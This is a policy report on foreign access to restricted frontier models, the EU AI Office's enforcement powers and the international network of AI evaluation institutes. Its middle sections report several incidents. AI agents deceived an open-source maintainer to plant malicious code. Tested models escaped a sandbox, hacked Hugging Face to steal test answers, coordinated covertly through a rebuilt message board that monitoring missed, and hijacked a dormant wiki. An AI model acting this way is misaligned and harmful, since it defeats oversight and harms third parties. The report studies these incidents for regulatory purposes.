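Chatham House criticised the exclusion of allied safety institutes because it weakened the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. CEPS wrote more bluntly that an EU which must "ask permission to view the threat aimed at its own infrastructure" was merely waiting in a queue that Washington could close overnight.

American security policy is a fairly new obstacle to European access to frontier AI. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) report, covers 375 models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It finds no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any models, though the Act's rules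 for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, but they did restrict several models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, to chosen users. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation. The evidence is a handful of recent cases, but they involve some of the models that regulators most want to see.

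### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by July. During these tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. AISI published a report on the incident in August and stopped its most dangerous cyber tests until about the beginning of October, when it had tightened its controls (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

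Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during this pause, on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a major model had bypassed the institute. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason. In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to widen access at home and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

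That wording points to Washington but is not conclusive. Ticong notes that Mythos 5 had also been limited to American organisations after a government review, yet AISI had tested it. The July incident may be part of the explanation. AISI had suspended its riskiest work and Anthropic had paused some of its own outside cyber tests, so early September was an awkward time to hand over a model with relaxed safeguards. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, so it could still do some pre-release work.

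TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected reactions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expected worse to follow and called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". In his view, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered this a loss for safety in general, because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have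 forced Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1, which the company was not offering there.

Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. He offered no evidence that this had influenced Anthropic. If access did depend on such things, Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok could cause another part of the British government to lose access to the next model, and ministers would have a reason to ask Ofcom to go easy. AISI has a similar problem, because it has to publish unwelcome findings about companies whose goodwill it needs. It published such findings in August and did not get to test a model in September. The order of events does not prove a connection, but an institute could fear losing access even if no developer threatened it.

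The exclusion did not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, drew on the institute's continuing tests of models before their release. The models tested included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). TNW had suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy, and by that test it was an exception.

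The EU's access has improved more slowly. On 10 September a Commission spokesman said that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, three months after Anthropic's first partners got the model (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. By then there was a newer version of Mythos, 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The EU has announced no later grant of access.

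### Permission from the developer and from its home state

To test a restricted model like Mythos, a foreign authority needed the developer to agree to share it and the US government not to object. Either could block a test without having to give the authority a reason.

| Model in 2026 | UK institute | EU authorities | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April and May | Tested it | Talks but no access | Anthropic's choice of partners; White House opposition to wider access |
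| Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Barred | Barred, days after an offer of access | The US directive |
| Mythos 5, from July | Testing by July | ENISA testing by 10 September | Talks over access for international partners |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No test before release | No access as of 10 September | Anthropic gave no reason |
| Mythos 5.2, by December | Tested before release | No access announced | Not public |

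The access OpenAI offered in May depended on the same two conditions. In late June it limited its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request. Even a company that wants to share a model with the EU can do so only while the US government allows it.

A nuclear regulator can inspect a reactor in its own country without asking anyone's permission. Japanese inspectors, for example, now have a legal right to enter a nuclear plant unannounced at any time. The operator cannot choose a friendlier regulator. Many countries buy their reactors from abroad, but their inspectors do not need the consent of the supplier's government to enter the plant. Their regulators may need design information from the supplier, but they can refuse to license the plant until they get it.

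A national regulator's right to inspect ends at the border. Austria's authorities cannot inspect a Czech reactor, however worried they are about it, and AISI and ENISA were in much the same position with Mythos.

Even in the United States, the order of 2 June made testing before release voluntary. The June directive showed that the government could stop a model when it wanted to, but a regulator also needs a routine right to examine models in order to use that power well. The EU has gone further on paper. Since August, its AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to a model without the developer's consent, but it would still need Washington's consent.

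## The EU AI Office and its powers over foreign developers

The EU AI Office has power over American companies that the UK's institute lacks, although it cannot make the American government release a model like Claude Mythos. It can make the companies' access to customers in 27 countries depend on answering its questions, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate them and seek fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Office should therefore be able to govern a developer on another continent, if any regulator can.

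### How the law reaches a company abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no staff, office or data centre in Europe. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Offering the model as a download or through online access counts.

A foreign developer must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents ready for the AI Office and cooperates with it. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why. This makes the role slightly more than a formality, but the appointment does not bring the company's assets or engineers into the EU.

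Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear incidents, and loss of control among these dangers. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

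A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and basic technical information, is exempt from preparing most of the documentation and from appointing a representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, so developers of the most powerful open-weight models have the same duties as developers of hosted ones. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model would achieve much less, because it would not remove copies already downloaded.

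### The powers and the size of a fine

Christoph describes the office's powers as a series of increasingly severe steps. The office first asks for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of outside experts raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require changes.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
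|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demanding technical documents, reports and other records | First requests on 24 August; questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Requiring a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
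| Fines (Article 101) | Penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Before demanding access or changes, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Settling this way saves years of litigation, but a regulator short of staff may be tempted to accept a weak offer.

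For a developer with worldwide turnover *T* in the previous financial year, the largest possible fine is

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T).

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit is the higher one and applies instead. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15 percent of turnover. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion.

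Basing fines on the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If a company's turnover rises from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, the maximum fine of 3 percent amounts to only 1 percent of its current turnover. The ceiling is also lower than the 4 percent allowed under the EU's data protection law and the 6 percent allowed under the Digital Services Act. A rich developer might accept a fine as a cost of doing business, but an order to withdraw its main product from Europe would be much harder to accept.

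### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler did not find the letters simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Supervision had been very cooperative until then, but now the office expected developers to have drafted their documents and worked out whether their models posed systemic risk. It asked extra questions of developers whose models did.

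Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the letters covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, and that it was high time for developers to get their house in order. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

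Those incidents were break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent the companies formal questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

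The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Four months is a short time for a new regulator. The Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months of gaining the power to do so, and none led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. But AI models change faster than social networks. Anthropic released two new versions of Mythos between the July break-in and the Commission's assessment of the replies. A two-year investigation would probably end after most people had stopped using the models it covered, though it could also examine how the company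 manages risk in general.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

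The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that many copies of the model had cooperated by turning an internal software tool into a message board, where one could post a working exploit for the others to use. OpenAI shut the board down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring system missed the behaviour, which came to light only through an unrelated outage.

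Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It informed the police and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests.

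#### How European authorities found out

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the attack. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that it had found out from a company's blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials were in a better position than Benifei to know, but by "public" they presumably meant OpenAI's announcement, since Hugging Face had already described the attack on 16 July without identifying the attacker. Either way, the Commission depended on OpenAI to tell it who was behind the attack.

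The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a developer five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish developers for violating it until August 2026, a few weeks after the attack.

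Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covered this case. Küsters argues that it probably did not, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the attack came from an unreleased model in an internal test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may escape the duty. As the European Digital SME Alliance, a small-business group, observed, OpenAI was already selling one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Europe, which supports their view.

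If that fact decides the matter, the duty to report depends on something largely unrelated to the danger. An unreleased model acting alone could do the same damage, or worse, without its developer having to report it. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that developers also need a clearer definition of "serious". In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI had not formally reported this to the AI Office. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims of an attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

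In another case, agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this, but Regnier has confirmed that the Commission received a report. He would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* rightly treats the date as the main issue, because a report that arrives months late, after journalists have covered the incident, does little to protect anyone.

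#### Comparison with a nuclear accident

The treaty that followed Chernobyl requires the state where an accident happened to warn the IAEA and the countries at risk. Under the AI Act, a company warns a regulator in one market. If the agents had broken into a hospital in Brazil, OpenAI's report to Brussels would not have guaranteed that Brazilian authorities were told.

The European reporting duty is stronger than the nuclear one in some respects. It covers harm that stays within one country, and it requires the developer to report possible remedies as well as the event. The Commission can now fine a developer that fails to comply, whereas the nuclear treaty provides for no fines. Under both, whoever had the accident is the first to judge whether it was serious enough to report.

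AI incidents are harder to trace to their source than nuclear ones. The monitors at Forsmark in 1986 picked up radioactive material that could only have come from a nuclear source, and the wind direction suggested it came from the Soviet Union. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whose. Other countries therefore depend even more on the developer's honesty, or on a home state that can compel the developer to disclose what happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI systems.

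### Regulating and promoting AI in the same office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, and is not a separate legal entity. Two of the units listed on the Commission's website, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", do work that resembles a nuclear regulator's. Others include "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination". The office is supposed to both help Europe's AI industry grow and police AI developers.

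The AI Office both promotes and regulates AI, as Japan's economy ministry did with nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. The EU requires its member states to keep their nuclear regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power and to give them a dedicated budget, but it has given its own AI regulator neither protection. The office's money and posts come out of the Commission's budget, so it competes for them with the Commission's other priorities.

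The danger is somewhat different from the one in Japan, where the ministry wanted the companies it regulated to succeed. The AI Office mainly oversees American and Chinese developers, while the Commission wants to promote European industry. A biased office might therefore be too harsh on OpenAI and too gentle with Mistral, the French developer. There is no public evidence of bias in either direction. But under this arrangement an American company can easily claim that a fine is really industrial policy, and the office would find that hard to disprove.

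Trade politics adds pressure in the other direction. The Commission both decides on the fines and negotiates the EU's trade agreements. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump by July. Commissioners who vote on a fine for OpenAI may also be thinking about tariffs on European cars. Christoph sees an advantage in enforcement by the Commission, because 27 national authorities have enforced data protection law slowly and unevenly. This is a fair point, but a single enforcer also gives a foreign government a single place to apply pressure.

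### Thirty-six evaluators

Stan reported that the unit evaluating advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect. That unit and the compliance unit had 71 people combined (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The figure of over 125 that circulated in the spring covers the whole office, including people who promote AI or work on health and robotics.

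The AI Office is due to gain more staff, but reports differ on when. McNeil wrote that 38 additional staff would begin monitoring companies, while Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 contract posts to become available during 2027. These may well be the same jobs. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

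The office's thirty-six specialists could probably examine a few models closely each year or read the documents of every large developer, but they would struggle to do both. The office may hire independent experts for an evaluation, though Christoph warns that few people are qualified to assess frontier models. Those who are qualified often work for the developers or hope to.

An amendment in force since 27 July has also added to the office's workload. It gives the office sole responsibility for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built by the same company as the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). National authorities handle most other systems, and many of them started late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, according to a European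 Parliament briefing cited by Yicai.

The shortage also limits the EU's ability to check developers' claims, according to an open letter sent to EU leaders in November by The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. They wrote that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results (Uuk). Without that capacity, the office would have to trust the developers, as Japan's old regulator trusted TEPCO on the tsunami risk.

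### Who checks the AI Office

The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts is the most promising internal check. Its alerts can start an evaluation, which makes it harder for the office to ignore a danger the panel has identified. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and the panel's job is to support the office. It judges models and has no mandate to report publicly on whether the office is timid or badly run.

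The AI Board consists of representatives from the member states. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November, it endorsed new rules for its members to elect a chair for a two-year term. Uuk's account of the meeting covers industrial AI, small companies, autonomous vehicles and the experience of national authorities, but does not mention the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate Advisory Forum, with members from business and civil society, had heard about enforcement on 16 November.

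Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A member of the public who thinks the office has done too little would find it much harder to get a court to intervene. The European Parliament can ask questions, as Benifei did, and anyone working with a developer can use the office's confidential whistleblower channel. That channel is for reports about developers, so an AI Office employee worried about political interference would have to go elsewhere.

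No one outside the EU reviews the office. The Act requires the Commission itself to evaluate the office's work and resources by August 2028. EU law requires foreign reviews of nuclear regulators, but the Act has no similar requirement for the office. Governments with no power of their own over OpenAI or Anthropic would have good reason to want such a review.

### How far market size goes

On the day the powers took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said they made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Such claims rest on an older idea that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Frontier models are very expensive to train, so their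 developers have a strong reason not to train a separate one for Europe.

The effect is strongest for rules about the model itself. If the AI Office persuades a developer to protect its weights better or to test for dangerous abilities before release, users in Kenya and Chile benefit too. Developers can more easily limit a change to one region when it affects only the service built around the model, as DeepSeek did with its privacy settings in South Korea.

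The threat of a fine has more influence on a developer that earns more of its revenue in the market in question. Suppose a company earns 20 percent of its worldwide revenue in the EU. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would cost it about eight weeks of European sales, so it would probably pay the fine and stay in the market. If it earns 0.3 percent of its revenue in Chile, the same fine under a Chilean law would cost it ten years of Chilean sales, and it would be better off leaving. Malta would be in the same position as Chile if it were not part of the EU.

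Even the EU's threat is weaker against a developer that would rather stay out of Europe. Companies have withheld some models from Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring. An American export order could also prohibit a developer from giving the AI Office access to a model. The developer's simplest option would be to keep the model off the European market, since the Act's duties begin when a model enters that market. European companies would then lose a useful product, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

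Withdrawing a model from the market would also harm the EU, which McNeil describes as deeply reliant on American software companies. The more European hospitals and businesses depend on a model, the more harm the Commission would do by recalling it, and developers know this. The threat is therefore most believable early, before a model becomes hard to replace.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. These models are often more capable than the ones on sale, and the attack on Hugging Face came from inside a developer's laboratory. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support by saying that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the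 relevant duties, but other lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. If the Commission's reading prevails, selling one model in Europe could bring a developer's internal work on others under European supervision. Otherwise, a company could run its most dangerous systems in-house for months before it had any duties to the AI Office.

European enforcement gives small states some protection, but they have no say in it. They cannot ask the AI Office to evaluate a model that worries them, and much of what developers tell the office is confidential. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on European findings if the EU produced them in a form that others can use. That would help if the office were willing to share evidence about a developer with governments that may be hostile to the developer's home state.

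The Financial Times reported in November that the EU was also renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that the American midterm elections had weakened Trump's resistance. Virkkunen said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN (Uuk).

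## The international network of AI safety institutes

The EU AI Office also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a standing group of ten public bodies, most of which have no power over developers. Its members test models together, compare their scores and write guidance on testing. They already show each other some of their work, so the network is the most obvious place for a peer review of AI regulators to start.

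### Ten members and a change of name

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are based, is not a member, although both China and the United States take part in nuclear peer review.

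Until December 2025 the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members confirmed the new name after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became their coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The members were arguably backing away from safety. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one dropped the word when it became CAISI that June. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the network's new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which connects trust in AI with adoption, jobs and business growth, and mentions no dangers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was more open about its aims in *International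 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It wrote that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests".

Britain's renaming of its institute also drew criticism. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It saw a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where flaws in the technology could endanger national security. The British institute's scope had narrowed, but a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

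A more favourable explanation of the network's new name is that the members settled on work they could all accept. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to score a test. The United States is not listed as a participant in the network's second and third joint exercises, but it did host the San Diego meeting. If a duller name helped keep the most important home state involved, it was probably worth accepting.

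The network had also focused on method from the beginning, so its work changed less than its name. But the work has narrowed. The 2025 exercises tested safeguards and harmful behaviour, which the network's 2026 guidance does not cover, and its accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no further joint exercise.

### One model, three sets of scores

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to compare methods rather than learn anything new about Llama, so they chose public tests, at least two of which were probably too easy for the best models. Their experts met weekly and recorded their choices, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

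| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text, some unanswerable) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to how much the model could write before the software cut it off and how the software picked the final answer out of the text. Either can make a correct solution count as wrong. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 percent. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the two margins of error added together, so some difference in method probably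 remained.

The reading test uses a score called F₁, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that match the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer that the model gives. A rambling answer therefore loses points for precision, and an incomplete one loses points for recall.

Here the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The Americans gave it detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British gave basic instructions without examples, and the Singaporeans added four examples. Nobody had made a mistake, but the American score was 9.4 points above the British one because it measured what the model could do with expert prompting rather than how it responded to plain instructions.

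A gap of that size matters when governments compare models. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model and GPT-5.5 scored seven points apart on a test of repairing software. The tests are too different to compare directly, but an institute could evidently make a foreign model look much worse through its choice of prompt, even if every number it reported was accurate.

Since all three teams tested the same model, the differences between their scores are evidence about the teams. The exercise exposed a problem in Singapore's set-up that Singapore might not have found alone, and the network published Singapore's original score next to the corrected one. This was a real check on competence, but it was easy to accept because no institute's reputation depended on how well Llama did school mathematics and the testers did not need Meta's permission.

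The American team also tested Llama's knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its worked examples in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Native speakers were central to the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how nine members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages ranging from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests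 in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different systems. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes graded them again.

The human graders judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, however, one model did 8 points worse in English than in its best other language, and the other did 14 points worse.

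The report does not show which model got which score. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and a Kenyan hospital choosing between them would want to know which scored higher. Keeping the models anonymous makes sense in an exercise about testing methods, especially as each language had only one full run and few graders, but it meant the public learned less about the models than the institutes did.

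The exercise was more informative about the automated grader, whose verdicts differed from those of institute staff in 18.9 percent of Japanese cases, 15 percent of Telugu cases and 10.6 percent of Mandarin cases. This usually happened because a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the grader marked the answer as safe because of the warning.

Even the human graders could not apply one standard everywhere. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so complying was legal there. Agreement between institutes therefore does not always indicate good testing, because they may be applying different laws.

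### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The reports on the second and third exercises both list nine participants, not including the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries.

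Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports in full. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group contained innocent requests that the agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by posting text that included a password.

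The larger agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent, far below the scores for chat in the second exercise. The testers thought this might indicate that agents are harder to make safe, but the pass rate mixes safety with competence:

pass rate = tasks passed / all tasks.

The low scores do not all represent danger. An agent could fail an innocent task because it was unable to complete it, and such execution failures were common, at about 30 percent in English. Tasks that graders could not assess also counted in the denominator. If an agent passed 72 of 156 tasks and graders could not assess another 24, its pass rate would be 46 percent, compared with 55 percent among the tasks they could assess.

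Two AI graders did worse than the one in the chat exercise. They disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average, usually because they were too lenient. One grader recorded that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

The British institute led a separate study, with the EU AI Office and Australia, of how test settings affect scores in cybersecurity. Two open models made ten attempts at each of 40 difficult hacking challenges and 79 easier ones. The choice of challenges affected scores most. Removing a tool or changing the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. In 2024, small changes in method had moved scores by several points. The 2025 study may have found less effect because its changes were modest and most of the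 difficult challenges were beyond both models in any setup. A stronger model might have benefited from the extra tokens, as Claude Mythos later did in the British tests.

One setting that did matter was temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Seah and colleagues found that raising it reduced the success of "Model E" but did not affect "Model F". The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, swaps the two models. The slip is minor, but it appears in the passage that advises other testers on how to choose their settings.

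Members also checked one another's work. Australia, Japan and South Korea validated Singapore's grading of the English answers. France noticed that Singapore's instructions asked the AI graders to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and tried a simpler version. South Korea varied the size of the models and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception that it thought might be a grading error. These checks were close to good peer review of a technical judgement, but they covered a single experiment and not how Singapore's institute is run.

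### The guidance of 2026

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. None of them commits a government to a view of how dangerous AI is. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance. They should check their results for faults, state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, allow others to repeat it, and give the main findings in terms policymakers can understand.

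The members also listed five questions they had not agreed on. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes had published papers on some of these questions by July.

| Open question | Paper by a member | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Should every evaluation start from a theory of how harm could occur? | None listed | |
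| What should come first when resources are short? | France | Decide which decision the result will inform, and start with light tests |
| What should evaluators disclose? | Canada | Be open about aims and methods, but withhold dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed | |
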